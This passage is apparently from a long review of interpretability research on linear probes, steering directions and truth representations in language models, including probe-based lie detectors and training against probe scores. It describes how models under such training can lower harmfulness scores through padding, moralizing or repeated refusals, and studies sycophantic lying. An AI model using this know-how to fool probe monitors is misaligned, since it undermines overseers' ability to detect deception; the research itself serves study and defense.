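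When Jia and Mu steered with eight directions from a probe for all three outcomes, 14 of 57 continuations (24.6 percent; 95 percent confidence interval, 15 to 37 percent) stopped carrying the error through, compared with at most 5 percent for any single direction. This happened only at the strongest setting. The single-direction result therefore rules out easy control along one direction at the layers they tried, but it does not settle whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

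Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how models switch from a correct factual answer to a wrong one when the user objects. They computed the mean difference between a model's activations when it gave in and when it held firm on the same question. They then removed this direction at every layer and tested the model on new questions.

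| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in the rate of giving in, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the most accurate direction had a clear effect, lowering the rate from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe accuracy, rather than statistical significance, predicts whether a direction affects behavior. The Qwen-1.5B direction had passed a significance test against shuffled labels.

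Three models cannot establish that pattern, because each direction comes from a different model and the models differ in more than accuracy. The interval for Qwen-1.5B also includes −4.8, so the effect there could be as large as in Qwen-7B, but the Llama interval excludes that value. Aamir and Bin Adil had a fourth direction, from Qwen2.5-14B with an AUROC of 0.720, but did not ablate it. They claim only that the direction contributes to giving in for Qwen-7B, where about three quarters of the behavior remained after they removed the direction.

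#### The computation behind a probe's score

A network may compute a concept in one set of components and choose its next word with another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for this in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation made of sparse features, each active on few inputs, which let them trace how one feature affects another. For each prompt, they traced the features that contributed most to the next word and, separately, those that contributed most to a probe's score. They used mean-difference directions as probes because of Marks and Tegmark's steering results.

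For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's next word. Removing those found only in the next word's graph changed that word on every prompt but lowered the score only to 101.8. For example, a model may recognise an insult quoted in a harassment report and still continue the report with a neutral word like "removed".

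Palit and colleagues' counts show considerable overlap between the two sets of features, which they describe as largely non-overlapping. For toxicity, about 190 features appeared only in the probe's graph and 166 appeared in both graphs, so 47 percent of the probe's features were shared. Across the four concepts they tested, the share ranged from 46 to 60 percent.

The separation was weakest for truthfulness. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the truth score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word on 25 percent of prompts. Removing the shared features lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the word on 67 percent, so most of what produced the score also influenced the next word. Some of these effects follow from the method, which selects features for their influence on the word or the score and then removes them. The effects on the target a feature was not selected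 for are more informative. The concept may also influence the rest of the reply even when the next word stays the same.

#### Invented entities and refusals

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

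Galeone and colleagues found an angle of about 83 degrees (a cosine of 0.12) between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for producing refusals. They built both directions from the model's output weights, not from the perfect probe. These weights give the direction in activation space that promotes each word. The detection direction contrasts cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" with confident ones like "The", and the refusal direction contrasts words like "cannot" with words like "Yes".

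They also computed a mean-difference direction from the activations. It separated real from invented entities perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and steering along it made the model invent more answers. Steering along the detection direction from the output weights reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. The two detection directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11, so there was no single detection direction whose angle could be measured.

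In a space with 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle therefore does not predict whether a behavior can be steered. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a structured data format, in code-block markers. In their experiment, adding one direction from the output weights removed the markers every time, yet that direction was nearly perpendicular to the one computed from activations with and without the markers. The angle alone would make this behavior seem as hard to steer as hallucination.

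The two behaviors differed in how well the steering direction also worked as a detector. The format direction was almost perfect, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Measuring this requires testing the direction on data, and two behaviors are too few to show that the test predicts steerability in general.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, steering along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obvious inventions and from 13 to 60 percent for subtle ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because in the earlier comparison of angles, on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question.

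### Steering through a pathway that is normally inactive

An intervention can also succeed when the network does not use the variable in the way the result suggests. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens in activation patching along a direction. Let p(A) and p(B) be the scores of inputs A and B along a direction v of length one. To patch from A into B, a researcher changes B's activation h(B) so that it has A's score along v and stays the same in every other respect:

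h′ = h(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) v

Suppose a variable x sets two components of an activation to (x, −x), and the next layer adds them. The sum is always zero, so x has no effect on the output. Input A has x = 1 and the activation (1, −1), and input B has x = −1 and the activation (−1, 1). Copying only the first component from A into B gives (1, 1), which changes the sum from 0 to 2. A researcher who sees the output change could conclude that the first component passes x on to the next layer.

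The patched direction (1, 0) combines two directions with different properties. Along (1, −1) the activations of A and B differ, but the next layer ignores any movement. Along (1, 1) the next layer responds, but the activations never differ, so this direction is dormant. With both scaled to length one,

v = (ignored direction + dormant direction) / √2

If A and B differ by d along the ignored direction, they differ by d/√2 along v, and the patch moves the activation by d/2 along each of the two parts. The ignored part determines the size of the patch, and the dormant part produces the effect. Patching along either part alone would not change the output, because the next layer ignores the ignored part, and A and B have the same score along the dormant part.

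This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and converts them to an output with 768 components, so at least 2,304 directions in the hidden activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". By optimising the effect of patching, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

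The same search found a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because many later components read from it, which leaves fewer directions that all of them ignore. They also connect the illusion to fact editing in models. Some edits to a layer's weights can change a fact even if the layer did not store it, and a dormant pathway would explain how.

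In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but concede that the examples have advanced the field.

The two-component example shows why the definition is open to dispute. One could equally say that the first component carries x, the next layer reads it, and the second component cancels the effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They doubt the cancellation description for real models because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and they find so much exact cancellation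 implausible. Under either description, changing x throughout the activation leaves the output at zero, so the network does not use x here if using a variable means that changing it alters the output.

A later paper, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), tries to avoid the problem by dividing activations into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than choosing directions by the effect of patching them. In the example, the two components depend on each other completely, and the patched activation (1, 1) never occurs naturally. If the parts vary independently, swapping one is more likely to produce an activation that the network could have produced itself.

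Steering is more likely than patching to work through a dormant pathway. A patch has an effect only if the two inputs differ along the direction, but a researcher can add any vector at any strength, including one along which natural activations never vary. Successful steering therefore shows that movement along the direction can change the behavior, but not that such movement normally causes it. A dormant pathway could also explain the effect of the likely-text direction on truth judgments.

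### Why a failed intervention proves little

A steering experiment tests one direction at a particular strength, layer and position, and a poor choice of any of these can hide a real effect. In Gemma, for example, code-block markers appeared in every reply at strengths below 2.5 and in none above 3.5, so an experiment that stopped at 2 would have found no effect. Suitable strengths also differ between models. The direction that Galeone and colleagues used against invented answers needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model.

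The token position of an intervention matters because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model's judgment of a statement has already been copied to other tokens, changing the activation at the end of that statement comes too late. The layer can matter as much, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments on Qwen.

If an ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since the network may hold it in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before a linear probe could no longer detect phrase start, even though it is a yes-or-no property. If they had stopped after one and found no effect, they would have learned little about whether BERT uses phrase starts.

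A network can use a variable that no linear probe can decode. Suppose two components of the activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the variable is whether they have the same sign. A later layer could easily compute this. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the two components, which is distributed symmetrically around zero in both classes, so the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

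Galeone and colleagues found a less artificial hint of this in Llama-3.2-1B. The model refused all the questions about invented entities, although the cosine between its detection and refusal directions was 0.20, almost as low as Gemma's. Some information about which entities were real must have affected the refusals by a route that these two directions do not capture.

### What each test supports

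| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What else could explain a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The activations contain the concept or something that predicts it | Whether the probe reads a correlate, and whether later layers use either | A nonlinear code, or too little data |
| Ablation | The output depends on something along the removed directions | Which variable that is, and whether the removal damaged other features | A copy elsewhere in the network |
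| Steering | Movement along the direction can change the behavior | Whether activations normally move that way | The wrong strength, layer or position, or too few directions |
| Swapping activations between matched inputs | The difference between the two inputs along the direction is enough to change the output | Whether a dormant pathway produced the effect, and what else differed between the inputs | A copy elsewhere, or a swap that covers only part of the variable |

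Swapping gives the most specific prediction of these tests. Suppose two résumés differ only in the applicant's gender. If the direction carries gender and the network uses it, giving the first résumé the second one's value along that direction should move its hiring score towards the second one's, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. The size of the change comes from the data, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a steering strength. Because the résumés are otherwise the same, the applicant's college cannot explain the result. Also swapping the whole activation at that layer can reveal a cancelling pair, since in the two-component example the partial swap changes the output and the full swap does not.

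Matched inputs are hard to construct for truth. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" differ in truth, but also in which city they name and how closely that name is associated with Canada, and a swap may transfer any of these. A prompt can instead state the fact, as in Jayabahu's game, where two prompts may differ in a single digit. That removes the difference in association, but the swap may then transfer a copy of the digit, in which case it does not test the model's judgment of what is true.

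## Whether a concept has a single direction to find

Asking whether a probe follows truth or a correlate assumes that the network has a single truth variable, which the probe either finds or misses. A language model could represent truth in at least three ways:

- It has one general direction that separates true from false statements of every kind, from geography to arithmetic to the plots of novels.
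- It has a separate direction for each kind of truth, and these directions have nothing in common.
- It has directions of every degree of generality side by side. Some work for all kinds of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one.

Marks and Tegmark's explanations for their perpendicular axes included both a general truth feature mixed with others and separate truth directions. The three possibilities predict different results for probes:

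| How the model represents truth | Probe fitted to one kind, tested on another | Probe fitted to many kinds, tested on those kinds | Probe fitted to many kinds, tested on a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | Succeeds if the fitting data rule out correlates | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Separate directions | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Directions of varying generality | Succeeds for some pairs | Succeeds | Depends on the new kind |

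A probe fitted to many kinds of statement can succeed on all of them even if they share no truth direction. Suppose the truth of each kind of statement moves the activation along its own direction, t₁, t₂ and so on, and these directions are perpendicular. A probe that uses the sum t₁ + t₂ + … as its direction can then separate true from false statements of every kind, because true and false statements of one kind differ only along that kind's direction. Success on the kinds used for fitting is therefore weak evidence of a shared truth feature, and success on a new kind is much stronger evidence.

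### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that different tasks have separate directions. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and fitted probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two collections of trivia questions, but usually did much worse on different kinds of task. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When a penalty forced most of the probes' weights to zero, probes for different tasks used mostly different components of the activation.

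A probe fitted to six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh. A probe fitted to all seven did nearly as well as the specialised probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding their weights together. Azizian and colleagues take this to suggest that the directions are nearly perpendicular, since overlapping directions would have interfered with one another.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similarly poor transfer across 11 models. Probes fitted to one question-answering dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Fitting probes to several datasets together raised the range to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

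The labels in Azizian and colleagues' experiments record whether the model's own answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether a given statement is true. A model may give a wrong answer without representing it as wrong, and the signs of a likely error may differ between a trivia question and a word problem. A probe could therefore transfer poorly between tasks even if the model had a general direction for statements it represents as true.

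### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that directions of varying generality coexist. They wrote or adapted statements for five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
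- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a logistic-regression probe fitted to any one type of truth worked well on the other four. Probes for definitional truth, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. These results are hard to reconcile with each type having an entirely separate direction.

Two further datasets involve lying. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from a standard benchmark, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. They count it as a lie when the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

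Probes fitted to the five types of truth almost completely failed on both datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe fitted to all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes fitted to one domain fail to find it.

It is less clear what this general direction represents. A probe that followed literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the expectation-inverted data, because the labels there are reversed. The joint probe has to score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false statements higher when the model is playing a dishonest person, which is possible only if the activations also encode something that reverses with the prompt. The joint probe may therefore follow something like "the speaker is doing what the listener expects", or it may add several directions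 together, as in the example of t₁ and t₂.

#### Why nearly perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. They replaced it with a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

weighted cosine = (w₁ · Σw₂) / (√(w₁ · Σw₁) √(w₂ · Σw₂))

Here w₁ is the direction of a probe fitted on another domain, and w₂ is the direction of a probe fitted on the test domain. The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

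The weighting matters because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have almost the same weights along the directions where activations vary and unrelated weights along the rest. They will then give almost the same scores, even though their ordinary cosine similarity is near zero.

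The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If the test domain's own probe ranks nearly all examples correctly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually rank them well too, so the close fit is not surprising. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe fitted to labeled examples from the test domain, so it cannot be used to predict success on a domain without labels.

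This weakens the argument from nearly perpendicular directions, but Azizian and colleagues also found that their probes transferred poorly.

### Isolating general and specific directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP, a version of the repeated fit-and-remove method that Kumar and colleagues criticised. It works as follows:

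1. Fit a probe to all the domains together, remove its direction from the activations and repeat. This gives several perpendicular general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
3. For each domain, fit new probes to what remains, using only that domain's examples.

The first general direction classified 85 to 100 percent of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Most of the directions from step 3 were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

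In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions between these extremes. They erased one type of truth at a time using LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label, and then fitted new probes to the other types. Each new probe still worked almost perfectly on its own type and fell to chance on the erased one. On the remaining types, some probes worked and others failed, depending on which type had been erased. A model that divides the activation space into parts shared by different sets of domains fit these results best when most of the capacity belonged to parts shared by three to six domains.

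Classification alone cannot show that a domain-specific direction represents truth, because a direction that tracked how closely a city is associated with a country would also be accurate in one domain and useless in others. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. Steering can at least show whether the directions affect the model's answers.

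#### Specific directions steer better

For this test, Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then steered at layer 15 with one general direction or one of 14 domain-specific directions. On average, the specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, which increased the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced that ratio by about 7 percent. The specific directions that worked mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

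This suggests that the direction that best matches the human concept across all domains may not be the one the model uses to answer a question. If the general direction is a sum of 14 equally weighted perpendicular directions, scaled to length one, then a push of length one moves the activation by only 1/√14, or about 0.27, along each of them. Most of the push would go in directions unrelated to the question. That would explain a weak effect, but a harmful effect requires some of those other directions to be harmful. The sycophancy direction was harmful, since it lowered the difference more than the general direction did.

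The test also somewhat favours the specific directions, because all its questions are factual and many of those directions come from factual datasets. A test about resisting a mistaken user might give a different ranking. All the directions are probe weights, and the general direction may have failed partly because such filters usually steer poorly. A mean difference over all the domains might steer better. The effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that they change the model's confidence but don't reliably reverse its answers.

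### Many directions classify truth well

Even within one domain, an accurate probe does not identify a unique direction. For example, Contrast-Consistent Search looks for truth without labels. Researchers can run it 20 times on a question-answering model, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and its accuracy hardly falls. Even probes with random weights average about 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets, if researchers swap the answers of any probe that scores below 50 percent. Yet removing only the mean difference between true and false examples reduces the accuracy of both Contrast-Consistent Search and ordinary supervised probes to about chance.

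A simple calculation shows that these results are compatible. Suppose true and false examples differ only in their averages, the noise is the same in every direction, and the two averages are 20 standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle φ to the mean difference classifies a share Φ(10 cos φ) of examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Twenty perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√20 with the mean difference, which makes a probe along any of them 98.7 percent accurate. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a probe along a random direction averages about 60 percent. Once the mean difference is removed, no probe does better than chance.

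Twenty accurate perpendicular probes may therefore all be reading one feature. Likewise, the general directions in Ying and colleagues' procedure need not correspond to separate features of the model.

In other cases, accurate probes follow different features. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, generalized Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to Contrast-Consistent Search by proving that a probe can bring both of the method's penalties to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The probe only has to give the statement a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and give the negation the opposite value.

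They tested the method by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

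Labels prevent such extreme errors but do not guarantee a stable direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several probes for maze properties in a small puzzle-solving network reached 78 to 85 percent accuracy, but their directions changed with the random seed used to fit them.

#### Several directions that change the answer

Steering does not identify a single direction either. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions to control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. Removing a direction from the activations should turn "Yes" into "No" for true statements, and adding it should turn "No" into "Yes" for false ones. They then tested random positively weighted mixtures of the directions in each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing these mixtures changed every answer, even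 with five directions in the set. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell from 100 percent with one or two directions to 27 percent with five.

These directions need not represent truth, because a direction for saying "Yes" would pass both tests. They are also unlikely to be independent copies of a truth variable, since removing one copy would leave the others intact. Yu and colleagues also identified the directions by optimising their effect on the output, which can find the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

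Cho and colleagues used a similar optimisation to look for the smallest set of dimensions that changes a model's judgment when swapped between correct and incorrect answers, and found that it contains at most five dimensions. They leave open what each dimension represents.

### How consistent truth directions are

Whether a general direction appears also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test on eight Llama models. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

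| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's negative results are due more to the models tested than to the probes, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low threshold because 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did clearly better with "and".

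The choice of layer could account for some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted to affirmative city statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked them correctly. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and one that does not reverse explained about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that does not reverse explained more. Bao and colleagues tested the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to this transition.

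Poulis and colleagues also found that truth probes generalize poorly in some cases, and that choosing a different layer does not fix this. At layer 25, a probe fitted to single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, which suggests a shared direction. But probes fitted to simple facts failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe fitted to these counting statements reached 0.82, so the model did encode some information about whether they were true. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the probe directions. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the originals.

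Similar wording does not fully explain good transfer between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of Marks and Tegmark's published results with a classifier that uses only the words. This classifier scored 0.50 when fitted to affirmative and negated city statements and tested on negated Spanish translations, while the mean-difference probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 in two Llama-2 models.

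#### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether different models share a direction. Llama, Qwen and Gemma activations have different dimensions, so they fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text. Let the matrix M convert activations from model A into estimates of model B's activations, and let N convert them in the opposite direction. A steering vector v from A becomes Mv in B. A probe w from A becomes Nᵀw in B, because w · Nh = (Nᵀw) · h for any activation h from B.

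Across 12 combinations of model pair and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations they kept a smaller share than the probe did. The models therefore seem more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Errors in the maps may explain part of the difference, because the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

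### If there is no single truth variable

The objection that a probe reads a correlate may wrongly assume that the network represents the concept with a single variable. If a model represents the truth of city statements with one feature and the truth of sums with another, a probe for city statements may have found exactly the feature the model uses for them. There would be no general truth variable for the probe to have missed.

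Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, allow that a model may have no single direction for truth. They propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. Uniformity comes in degrees, and they describe it as a pragmatic requirement. A model that represented truth differently in different domains would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not decode them in a new domain without knowing where to look. Better methods might recover a useful kind of uniformity, for example by predicting which layer to read for each type of statement.

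A probe can read a correlate of a concept even if the network does not represent the concept anywhere. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts and 0.55 on sycophantic lies does not do what its designer intended, even if the model contains no better direction.

The designer also needs the probe to keep tracking the concept as training changes the model. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, factual probes detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, before chat training. Newly fitted probes reached only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, a similar separation appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

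The two views suggest different remedies. If the model has one general truth variable, fitting the probe on contexts where truth and its correlates disagree should eventually isolate it. If the model has different directions for different kinds of statement, a new kind may require new labels, however much data we have about the old ones. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most diverse data possible, but warn that the detectors may still miss a new type of deception.

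## The argument that rewarding a probe score strengthens correlates

A reward computed from a probe's score can reinforce anything that raises the score. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a proxy measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal. For probes, the argument has four premises:

1. The score responds to a correlate as well as to the concept.
2. Training can raise the correlate without raising the concept.
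3. Raising the correlate costs less per unit of score.
4. Nothing else in training penalizes the correlate.

According to this argument, rewarding a probe's score strengthens the correlate the probe reads, such as a confident tone in the case of a truth probe. The argument also applies to penalties, since a model can lower a harmfulness score by removing things that usually accompany harm.

The argument applies only to training signals that rise and fall with the probe score. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* discusses a wider range of methods, describes some as more worrying than others, and presents those that shape how a model generalizes as the most promising.

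### Two routes from a score to a model's weights

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and let s(y) be the probe's score for that output. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of a probe-based penalty into two parts. For a reward, and leaving out their sum over tokens, it is

gradient = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

Here E is an average over outputs sampled from the model, and ∇ is the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest.

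The term with log π(y) makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the score only selects among outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes this as the usual case in reinforcement learning, where the reward does not depend explicitly on the model's weights. The term with ∇s(y) raises the score of a given text by changing the activations that the probe reads.

Which parts operate depends on how the researcher computes the score:

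- If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, training only selects outputs.
- If the probe reads the current model but the training program treats the score as a constant, each update still only selects outputs. The activations can nevertheless drift between updates.
- If the gradient passes through the score, training also changes the activations directly.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the direct gradient. The model writes an answer, a probe gives each token a score z for harmfulness or dishonesty, and training backpropagates the penalty max(0, 1 + z) through the activations.

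For a linear probe, the direct gradient pushes activations along the probe's vector w. Suppose a layer adds Wg to the residual stream, where g is a vector of hidden values and W is a weight matrix. The gradient of w · Wg with respect to W is wgᵀ, so a training step of size η changes the layer's contribution by η(g · g)w. Changes to earlier weights pass through more computation, so they may move the activation in a somewhat different direction.

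In the two-dimensional example with concept t and correlate f, selection depends on how heavily the direction weights each feature when it reads an activation. The direct gradient depends on how much each feature changes when training adds the direction. If f varies independently of t, the filter is safer for selection and the mean difference is safer for the direct gradient. If f and t agree on 95 percent of examples, the filter is safer on both routes. If they always agree, neither direction is safer than the other.

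In thousands of dimensions, a direct push can also move the activation mostly in directions unrelated to either feature. In the earlier calculation, a mean difference estimated from 50 examples per class lay about 73 degrees from the concept's direction, so a push of length one along it would move the activation 0.29 along the concept's direction and 0.96 at right angles to it. Under selection, that error matters only if the model's outputs differ along those other directions.

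### Whether the score responds to a correlate

Many truth probes clearly respond to correlates, and better data for fitting them may not solve the problem. A researcher has to know about a correlate to remove it, and choosing probes by their accuracy can favor a contaminated one, as in the two-dimensional example. Real activations also encode many features, so removing one correlate may leave others.

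A probe can also stop responding to the concept. Ying and colleagues' probes for five types of truth were barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies. On outputs like these, the score barely depends on truth, so even a weak correlate can determine which answers training rewards.

### Whether the correlate can rise alone

Selection can reinforce only outputs that the model already produces. If all of its confident answers are also true, rewarding confidence also rewards truth, so selection does not strengthen the correlate (confidence) alone.

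This protection fails on questions the model cannot answer. If all its sampled answers are false, any consistent difference in their scores must come from something other than truth. Even a small weight on confidence then makes the confident false answers more likely. Some training methods enlarge these small differences by comparing each output only with others for the same prompt. Fel and colleagues, for example, standardize the scores within each group of 32 attempts, though they also shrink the penalty when the task rewards in a group barely differ.

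Giving the model an honest alternative can help. Prasad and colleagues let their model retract a doubtful claim, so it could earn reward without knowing the right answer.

Even when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can still lower the score by changing the text it writes. If the harmfulness score is an average over tokens, adding harmless sentences lowers it even if the harmful ones remain. In long training runs with a frozen copy, Fel and colleagues saw answers turn into moralizing passages or repeated refusals that scored low for harmfulness.

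*Alignment via Training Against Probes* offers a different remedy for the direct gradient. It updates the probe after every training step so that the probe can follow the concept if the concept's representation moves. But the updates use the same labeled examples as the original fit. If a correlate always agrees with the concept in those examples, the updated probe may still read the correlate instead of the concept.

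### When the correlate is the cheaper way to raise the score

Suppose the score is αt + βf, raising t by one unit costs p, and raising f by one unit costs q. If these costs stay constant, a fixed budget raises the score more through f when

β/q > α/p, or equivalently q/p < β/α

The ratio β/α is the correlate's weight divided by the concept's weight. The correlate is the better choice when increasing it by one unit takes less than β/α times the effort of increasing the concept by one unit. The table gives this threshold for the two-dimensional example.

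| Relation between f and t | Mean difference | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | f costs less than 60% as much as t | f costs less than 5% as much as t |
| Agree on 95% of examples | f costs less than 97% as much as t | f costs less than 74% as much as t |
| Always agree | f costs less than t | f costs less than t |

Similar conditions appear in research on strategic classification, which studies how people change their behavior to get a favorable decision from a scoring rule. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) proved in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* that, with constant unit costs, a person can reach a passing score at the lowest cost by putting all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio of contribution to cost. If a probe has many correlates, a single one that is easy to strengthen may therefore matter more than the average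 contamination.

If each further unit costs more than the last, the best strategy spreads effort over every feature that contributes. When the cost grows with the square of the effort, Efthymiou and colleagues' result gives

(rise in f) / (rise in t) = (β/α) × (p/q)

The correlate then rises even if it is harder to increase than the concept, so the argument does not require it to be easier. The relative difficulty determines which of the two rises more. The concept also rises in this case, and the outputs may improve overall.

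#### Where a price comes from

A network in training does not have a budget or compare prices. The closest equivalent is a penalty on drifting from the original model, which many reinforcement-learning methods include. This is usually a multiple k of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. If training maximizes the average score minus this penalty, the best new distribution is

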